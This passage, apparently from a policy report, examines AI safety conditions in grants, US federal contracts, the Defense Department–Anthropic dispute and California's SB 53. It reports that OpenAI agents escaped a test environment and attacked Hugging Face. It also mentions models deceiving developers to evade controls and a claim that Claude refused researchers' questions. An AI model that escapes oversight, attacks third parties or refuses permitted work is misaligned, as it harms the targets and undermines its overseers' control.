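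Eurostars, a European grant programme for research by innovative small companies, requires more analysis from applicants, who must complete an ethics self-assessment. Eureka (2026), the network behind the programme, lists AI and "misuse or malevolent use" among the most common issues and warns that ethics checks and audits may follow. These requirements are closer to a mandated safety plan than anything in the EuroHPC calls.

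### How often US grant notices mention AI risks

American agencies describe each grant competition in a notice of funding opportunity, which sets out the purpose of the money, who may apply, how reviewers will choose, and what winners may not do. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched these notices for rules about AI. They gathered 40,514 complete notices that civilian agencies had posted on Grants.gov between 2009 and 2024. A search for terms such as "machine learning" and "foundation model" produced 633 matches. After reading these, they kept 407 notices that funded AI or encouraged its use.

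Nine of the 407 notices, or about 2%, contained criteria or restrictions specific to AI. The rest included about 108 training and education programmes, where an AI rule might serve little purpose, but also projects with obvious risks. Bateyko and Levy counted 25 notices in areas such as policing, education and health care that resembled uses the White House budget office considers high-impact. An agency that buys a high-impact system must assess its effects, test it before use and monitor it, but those rules don't apply when the agency funds similar work through a grant.

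Most of the nine notices either asked applicants to disclose something about their use of AI or discouraged them from using it. The Department of Energy asked which methods a project would use and who would be responsible for them. The Library of Congress banned the use of generative AI to produce teaching materials. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" for treating water pollution. A State Department notice excluded AI projects partly because the department had no expert who could evaluate them.

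The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, came closest to requiring outside verification. In a 2018 competition for tools against human trafficking, it required winners to hand over their AI prototypes at the end for a third party to audit. In January 2025, just after the period that Bateyko and Levy studied, it asked applicants for criminal justice research to identify the risks that their AI posed to safety and rights, which is the analytical half of a safety plan.

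In another of their examples, the National Institute of Standards and Technology paid local governments to map the insides of buildings with laser scanners, and expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and warn the occupants. The scoring criteria gave credit for understanding the programme's goals but did not mention lasers, so applicants had to guess how much the safety explanation counted. Bateyko and Levy argue that agencies may also lose track of requirements scattered through a notice in this way, and so enforce them inconsistently.

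The count of nine is probably too low for the government as a whole. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of their notices to Grants.gov, and the sample lacks NIH and another major research funder, the National Science Foundation. The study also excluded general conditions, such as rules on data management, unless the notice applied them to AI. An agency may also add terms to the award itself. Even so, 2% is so small that the practice is unlikely to be common, even allowing for these omissions.

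The gap was partly deliberate. The Biden administration exempted grants from its 2024 guidance to agencies on managing AI risks, even though civil liberties groups had asked it to include them. Its parallel policy on biosecurity did apply risk controls to grant money. The Trump administration replaced the AI guidance in 2025 and kept the exemption for grants.

### Adding a condition after the award

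Bateyko and Levy begin with a case from public housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development gave local housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime. Some officials used the cameras, in certain places with facial recognition, to watch tenants and gather evidence for evictions. Members of Congress demanded that the department step in, but it replied that the officials had broken no rule. It could ban automated surveillance only in later grants.

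The department could do little because agencies can rarely impose new rules once funding has begun. A grant is an agreement, and the notice sets out its terms for applicants. An agency can try to recover money from a recipient that strays from the stated goals, though Bateyko and Levy note that agencies seldom do so. In the housing case, officials had bought cameras for security, which was the grant's purpose, so there was no clear breach to punish. A funder that wants a safety plan has to request it before making the award and state then that the recipient must follow it.

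The important risks of an AI project may emerge halfway through it, and public compute programmes have more room than grant agencies to adapt their terms. The University of Bristol can change the access terms for its supercomputer whenever it reasonably sees a need, for instance after a change in technology or regulation. The new terms apply once the university posts them, and users accept them by continuing to use the machine. EuroHPC's science allocations last six months, so a condition added in response to a new danger could reach most users within that time.

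This freedom can leave a company that has planned a year's work around an allocation facing more demanding terms when it has little power to bargain. UKRI's *Meeting terms and conditions for funding* reserves an even broader right to end grants at any time. As with the cancelled American grants, recipients have less reason to comply when a funder seems likely to withdraw support for reasons unrelated to compliance. The university's promise to give advance notice of material changes helps a little.

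### The burden on small teams

Most users of public supercomputers are not building anything dangerous. If a doctoral student training a model to predict the strength of alloys had to write about biological weapons, neither the student nor the public would gain much. Writing a plan also takes up a larger share of the work on a small project. Gateway aims to give users access within two months of applying, for projects that last at most three months. Several weeks of safety review would add considerably to that schedule, and a university laboratory has no compliance department to handle it.

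Bateyko and Levy cite testimony to Congress that having to certify compliance can delay applicants for American grants or keep them from applying. They also accept that AI may play too minor a part in many projects to justify extra oversight. If every applicant writes a plan, officials who already struggle to monitor recipients will have to read thousands of plans for harmless projects, and may miss the few for dangerous ones.

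A funder can meet much of the objection by requiring more of applicants who ask for more computing time. Britain already does this roughly, since ethics counts towards the score in the open access call but not in Gateway. To do it consistently, a funder might ask nothing extra of Gateway users, a page from those with 50,000 hours, and a full plan with outside review from anyone who wants a million hours. The last group, which would include Sovereign AI's startups, would be small enough for competent people to read every plan, and could receive its hours in instalments.

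Computing is an imperfect measure of danger, however. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, a million GPU hours comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 2% of the 10²⁶ at which South Korea's law begins to treat a system as high-performance. By that standard, even the largest British allocations are modest, and a critic could say that none needs a safety plan.

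But a specialised model can be risky at a much smaller scale. Engineering biology is one of the open access call's priorities, and a model that designs proteins or genetic sequences may matter more for safety than a far larger one that writes text. A team can also take a powerful model that someone else has released and use a few thousand hours to remove its safeguards. A funder would therefore need a second trigger based on subject matter. A short list of questions could identify these projects, as Eurostars' self-assessment does for ethics, and the alloy researcher would only have to tick a few boxes.

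Funders can also place the duty on the institution. The US National Science Foundation requires institutions to have a plan for training people in responsible research. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires public bodies to have a gender equality plan, and relies on their own declarations and spot checks. A university can write one such plan for hundreds of projects, which spares small teams most of the work. For AI, the institution could employ the testing staff and maintain the procedure for stopping a release, and each risky project would only have to say how it would use them. But the plan may have little to do with the research in any particular laboratory, and the funder may receive only the institution's statement that it has a plan.

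## US federal contracts for AI: which safety duties the government writes in

American agencies attach more AI conditions to contracts than to grants, but those conditions don't require a safety plan from the vendor. Under federal rules, the agency assesses the risks of an AI system, and the vendor must hand over documents, protect government data and allow tests.

### Memoranda that bind agencies

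The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets AI rules for federal agencies by memorandum. A vendor takes on a duty under these rules only when an agency writes it into a contract.

The Biden administration's main memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, gave agencies 180 days to publish a compliance plan. It also required them to follow minimum practices for assessment, testing and monitoring wherever AI could affect people's safety or rights. From December 2024, an agency had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB, but worked for the agency that wanted the system. M-24-18, which OMB released in October 2024, told agencies to use their contracts to get the information they needed from vendors.

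The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 kept the compliance plans, the minimum practices and the waivers. It merged the two risk categories into one, called "high-impact", and gave agencies another year to apply the practices. M-25-22, on purchasing, told agencies to favour American AI, avoid dependence on one supplier, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which carried out an executive order against what the president called "woke AI". It told agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality, into their contracts for large language models.

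An agency's compliance plan is a kind of safety plan, but the customer writes it, not the vendor, and the memoranda set no fine or budget cut for departing from it. The rules affect vendors indirectly. If a vendor withholds what an agency needs for its risk assessment, the agency should not use the system, and the vendor may lose the sale.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other agencies can order. In 2026 it drafted a standard AI clause for these contracts. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), companies objected to the first draft, dated 6 March, over its breadth, its ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence it gave the government, and GSA's use of an informal procedure. GSA postponed the clause and published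 a new version in June.

The June version replaced the ban on foreign components with a softer duty to "maximize" the use of models that American companies develop and run (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But the duties still passed down the whole supply chain, so they could reach companies that had no contract with the government (Holland & Knight, 2026). PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called this pass-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also asked for a phased start and warned about the compliance burden.

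GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline and issued the clause's final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new solicitations from that date, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

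The final clause covers less than its predecessors. It applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own back-office work is exempt.

The table compares GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with descriptions of the final clause in MeriTalk, in Mondaq and in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

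| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Vendors may use only American systems | Vendors must maximise their use of systems developed and run in the United States |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Vendors must make commercial efforts to keep the system truthful and nonpartisan | Vendors must make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Weaker safeguards | Vendors must notify the government within seven days | Vendors must notify the government within seven days |
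| Government tests | Agencies may run automated tests, including for safety | Agencies may run automated tests, including for safety |
| Suspension | Agencies may suspend use until the vendor fixes the problem | Agencies may suspend use at any time |
| Cost of removing the system | Vendors pay reasonable costs if the agency ends the contract for breach of the unbiased AI principles | Vendors pay no more than 25% of the affected order after termination for cause |

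### What a vendor must document

The March draft required vendors to provide documents on request, including records of how the system makes decisions, the vendor's methods of testing for bias, the system's known limitations, the effectiveness of its privacy controls, and anything else an agency needed for the impact assessment that OMB requires. But vendors only had to supply "existing commercial documentation". A developer could send its published system card, which summarises a model's abilities, tests and weaknesses, without analysing how the agency would use the model.

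The final clause relies partly on attestations. A contractor that builds a product on someone else's model must make its best efforts to vet the subcontractors that handle government data. According to Wiley, it can show this with signed statements from the subcontractors and a record of its own checks. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that existing audit and certification documents may also count. The contractor remains responsible for requirements that depend on a model it does not control, so it needs the developer to tell it about incidents and changes.

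Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, and they have 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data. The duty closest to a safety plan is the seven-day notice of weaker safeguards. In the March draft, the vendor had to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it and any new risks. This information is useful, and few vendors would volunteer it. However, the vendor doesn't need approval, and the change may already be live when the notice arrives. The final wording also covers only a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance, and the vendor is the first to judge what is material.

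None of these documents commits a vendor, as a safety plan can, to do anything about a danger it has not yet found.

### What the government may test, and what follows a failure

The government's right to test is one of the stronger parts of the clause. Under the March draft, agencies could run their own benchmarks at any time on the system as deployed for government users, and vendors had to supply the tools. Agencies could keep the questions secret so that vendors could not prepare their models for them. The final clause keeps the right to automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".

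Agencies have no duty to use this right, though. The March draft set no timetable for tests and no safety score that a model had to reach. An agency without specialists may never run a test, so the chance of a check (p in the formula from the first section) depends on each agency's staff and interest. The tests also examine a system the government is already using, so they can't delay the release of a dangerous model to the public.

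If a test goes badly, the agency can suspend the system. Under the March draft, the suspension would have lasted until the vendor fixed the problem, whereas the final clause lets the government suspend use at any time. Because an agency can often order a competing product from the same catalogue, the chance that a breach brings punishment (q) may be fairly high.

The vendor's loss varies widely. On a $4 million order, the cap on removal costs is $1 million, and the vendor also loses whatever the agency had not yet paid. But some deals bring in almost nothing at first. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered its Claude models to all three branches of government for $1 in August 2025. A vendor that sells at such a price is investing in later orders, so the main threat to it is losing those orders.

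The March draft made a vendor liable for the costs of removing the system if its model breached the neutrality principles, but it attached no equivalent liability to weak safety guardrails. An agency could still have ended the contract under the ordinary rules for breach, but the draft shows that GSA was most concerned to punish breaches of neutrality. The final clause has mostly dropped the neutrality language. Will reports that it requires reasonable efforts to make the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty.

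### Whom the clause protects

Most of the clause protects the government as a customer. The government owns its data and any custom work. Vendors may not train their models on that data without permission, and they must keep it apart from other customers' data, store it in approved places and delete it when the contract ends. The rules on foreign control serve the same purpose. The March title referred only to safeguarding AI systems, but GSA named the final clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems".

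Some of these duties also benefit the public. Government data includes tax, health and benefit records, so citizens gain when a vendor handles it carefully. They also gain when officials can oversee a model, intervene, and see a summary of the steps it recorded, as the duties require. A person whose claim an agency rejects with the help of AI has a better chance of correcting a mistake if an official can trace how it arose. The seven-day notice and the safety tests could also reveal faults that affect a vendor's other customers, although the vendor has to correct them only in the version it sells to the government.

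The final clause does little about models that help people cause harm outside government. It passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, and Will quotes its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, as writing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". This approach makes sense for protecting data, because a developer that never sees a record can't leak it, but it makes less sense for safety. The company that trains a model decides what dangerous abilities it has and how well it resists misuse, yet it may have no duty under this approach if somebody else runs the model.

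One provision of the March draft worked against vendors' safety policies. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The vendor did not have to retrain the model to comply. But if, for example, a company forbade all its customers to use its model for mass surveillance, it could not have enforced that rule against a federal agency wherever such surveillance was legal. PSC welcomed a narrower licence in the June version. It is unclear how much of the ban on refusals survives in the final clause. The Defense Department had meanwhile made a similar demand of Anthropic, with much larger consequences.

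### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy Anthropic had written for government. In July it signed a $200 million contract with the company. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

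In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department can bar its contractors from using a designated company's products in department work, so the designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as its contract with the department. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the label has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries.

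The department's argument is about reliability in war. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the department's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The wider principle is that elected governments and the law should decide what an army may do. If every software supplier could add its own limits, a commander might not know in advance which tools would work.

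Anthropic accepts part of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, and argues that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also contends that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and did so without giving it the notice and chance to respond that the law guarantees.

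A buyer may refuse a seller's terms, and the department could have bought its AI elsewhere. The dispute is mainly about whether the department could also exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work. Two courts have reached different results, partly because the two laws are worded differently.

On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California struck down the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and the court found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements, and it issued a permanent injunction.

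The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law applied, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the government did not have to prove malice, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The majority also accepted that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. The judges found the department's procedural lapses harmless. They attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no link to its speech.

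In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the ruling, pointing out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited and that the government kept using Claude after calling it a danger. The firm also asks how far the reasoning extends, and whether it would cover a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) likewise says the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

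Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The government opposed a rehearing by the full court on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

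The department was willing to impose a heavy loss on a vendor for keeping a safety restriction, while a vendor that weakens one risks modest losses under GSA's clause. Officials punished firmly where their own aims were at stake, as with the Korean ministry's rule on independent models. A company drafting a safety plan could reasonably conclude that it should leave out any limit on what government customers may do.

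However, the case does not show that the pressure works. Anthropic kept its two limits and went to court. The government was also divided, and a threat from one department is weaker when another part of the government is offering the company more business. On 27 October GSA announced a wider agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, with no minimum purchase.

### Section 1513 and the security of military AI

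Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The framework covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI systems for the department. The risks listed include disloyal employees, corrupted training data, tampering by adversaries and theft. The department must then write the framework into its purchasing rules, and it may build on its existing cybersecurity certification scheme.

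These standards would protect a model from outsiders, but would not address how the department uses it or what it does when it works as its developer intended. The public would still benefit if the standards prevented theft, because a thief could remove a powerful model's safeguards and pass it on.

Congress set no deadline for putting the framework into effect. It asked for a status report by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law, but it is unclear whether the department delivered one. Such a report would place no duty on contractors. The standards cannot bind contractors until the department changes its purchasing rules or writes the standards into particular contracts.

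### Two voluntary arrangements

The Trump administration has sought earlier and broader safety commitments outside its contracts. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. This addresses the timing problem that GSA's clause leaves open, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute lacks such access. A month may be enough to find an obvious danger while the developer can still fix it. But a developer can decline without breaching a contract or facing a penalty.

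The leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, the day after GSA issued its final clause and four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures go further than GSA's clause because they concern how a company governs all its work on AI and bring in an outsider to check it. However, the accord is legally weaker because the government can't enforce it in court.

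A company may still keep a voluntary promise if it fears how the government could respond to a breach. The Anthropic dispute gives companies some reason for that fear, but the government can use the same power just as easily to push them to drop safeguards. A contract term would be more predictable. In its March draft, GSA already asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. GSA could likewise ask for access before public release, and agencies could then suspend orders from a vendor that refused.

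## California: vendor statements for state contracts and safety plans required by law

California has tried to influence AI companies both as a customer and as a lawmaker. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to design a certification for companies that want state contracts. A state law, SB 53, already required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, whether or not they sold anything to the government.

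### The certification for state contractors

California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies seeking state business. The companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias in models, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. Officials could add other harms to this list, but the order does not mention models that escape their developers' control, attack computer networks or help people make weapons.

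An explanation is worth more than a bare attestation, but the order does not require vendors to analyse their risks or commit to future steps, and it does not provide for inspections. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that vendors that misrepresent their safeguards could still face claims under existing laws on fraud in government contracts. Those laws punish false statements, so a cautious vendor can protect itself by describing its safeguards in general terms.

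The order's language is also tentative. The new certifications "may be incorporated" into contracting, and the order describes them as "allowing" companies to attest, which leaves open whether a vendor could decline. Ropes & Gray expects certification to be required. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* notes, however, that the certification could apply to more than AI companies.

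The 120 days ended on 28 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI*. The departments may have given Newsom their recommendations privately, but the state does not appear to have published any, and there is no sign of a certification in force. When Newsom listed California's AI measures in another order that September, he mentioned N-5-26 but no certification resulting from it.

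In N-5-26, Newsom also asked for recommendations on how to keep companies out of state contracts, including by suspension, if a court has found that they unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Exclusion would be a heavy sanction, but it would depend on a court judgment, not on whether the vendor had kept to its explanation. He also told the state's chief information security officer to review federal decisions to label companies supply chain risks. If the officer finds a label improper, the state will help its agencies keep buying from that company. Ropes & Gray connects this to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. A vendor that lost federal work for keeping a safety restriction could still sell to California.

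The state had a legal reason to use its contracts. In December 2025 President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of those laws, but proposed leaving states in control of their own AI purchases. Ropes & Gray therefore thinks contract conditions may survive a federal challenge better than industry-wide rules. Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws, so California's general law remains in place.

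### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. South Korea's law uses the same number, and in SB 53 it clearly means the total used in training. The strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, which Fortune (2026) describes as those with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

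According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals has no such duty to comply. The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident could involve the model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

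The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, summarises the required contents as governance, alignment with recognised standards, and procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing major risks. In more detail, the developer must describe:

- the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, and the safeguards it applies beyond them
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
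- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it responds to serious incidents
- how it makes sure that staff follow the framework

This is a nearly pure form of management-based regulation. Nobody in government has to approve a developer's framework before it takes effect. The developer could set its thresholds so high that no model crosses them for years, or disclose that it seldom uses outside assessors.

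Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Legislature exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law, which may encourage candour but prevents outsiders from using the reports to check a developer's public claims.

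The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a developer lost control of a model and the model broke into another company's computers, the developer could therefore argue that it need not tell the state.

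Employees may know about breaches that a developer does not report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty against a developer for not following its framework.

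That penalty is at most $1 million per violation. This is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in this group, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day, though several violations could add up to more. The Act also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Enforcement in the first year

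About a month after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without required safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

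OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous.

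OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but a developer that can settle the meaning of its plan on the day it releases a model has much freedom to decide whether it has complied. A competent official reviewing the framework in advance could have asked OpenAI whether both conditions had to apply. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would enforce the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

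California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a far more serious episode, in which hundreds of the company's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not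 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices and could in principle cover a breach of SB 53. There is no public sign that California has collected any penalty under SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. He seeks a fine of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.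 If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could count many more if it found that OpenAI had misled large numbers of customers, but an order to change its testing would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows them to seek a court order if they have lost money or property. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". All five companies are large enough that SB 53 probably requires them to have a framework. The plaintiffs therefore seem to be challenging the quality of such plans, which SB 53 itself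 gives nobody a clear way to contest.

### From company plans to outside checks

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire these organisations or auditors.

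Newsom took up that question on 18 September. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, he set deadlines for carrying out the two laws. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete initial work on auditors. He also asked the agency to study four changes to the state's AI safety laws:

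- placing verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical incident to include more losses of control

Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch revived part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also changed its position, calling in August for SB 53 to go further after lobbying against it in 2025. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also make it harder for competitors to catch up with OpenAI.

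The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends mandatory standards, outside testing and power for the state to shut down a dangerous model. These recommendations bind no one unless the legislature enacts them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The table compares existing law with the proposals as described in that article and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

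| Subject | Law in November 2026 | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside testing | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Licensed auditors test models during training, development and deployment |
| Choice of auditor | Developers choose | The state considers assigning auditors |
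| Critical incidents | Developers report within 15 days | Developers report within 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | The law protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |
| Emergencies | The state has no special power to shut down a model | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
| AI that designs AI | Developers assess the risks of using models internally | The state can cap the practice, and developers disclose how much computing they use for it |

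Minimum standards would prevent a developer from meeting its legal duty with an undemanding plan. They would also give developers less flexibility, and officials would have to keep them current as models change. The agency's report has licensed auditors turn the standards into tests, which would let the details change faster than a statute can.

Auditors would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, so a developer could not suppress a bad result. The suggestion that officials assign the auditors is meant to address concerns about independence. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

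Officials could use the shutdown power when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. Halting a major model even for a few days could cost its developer far more than SB 53's largest fine. But a developer could ignore much of its safety framework without causing an emergency that would justify a shutdown.

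The legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lawmakers will have to decide, among other things, how many companies to cover. The governor's office describes standards for all AI companies, while UA.News describes duties for major developers. Continuous outside testing would be much harder for a start-up to afford than for OpenAI.

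The agency also suggests funding CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. If California builds it, the state could bring safety plans back to public compute by requiring one from anyone who requests a large allocation.

### Illinois and New York

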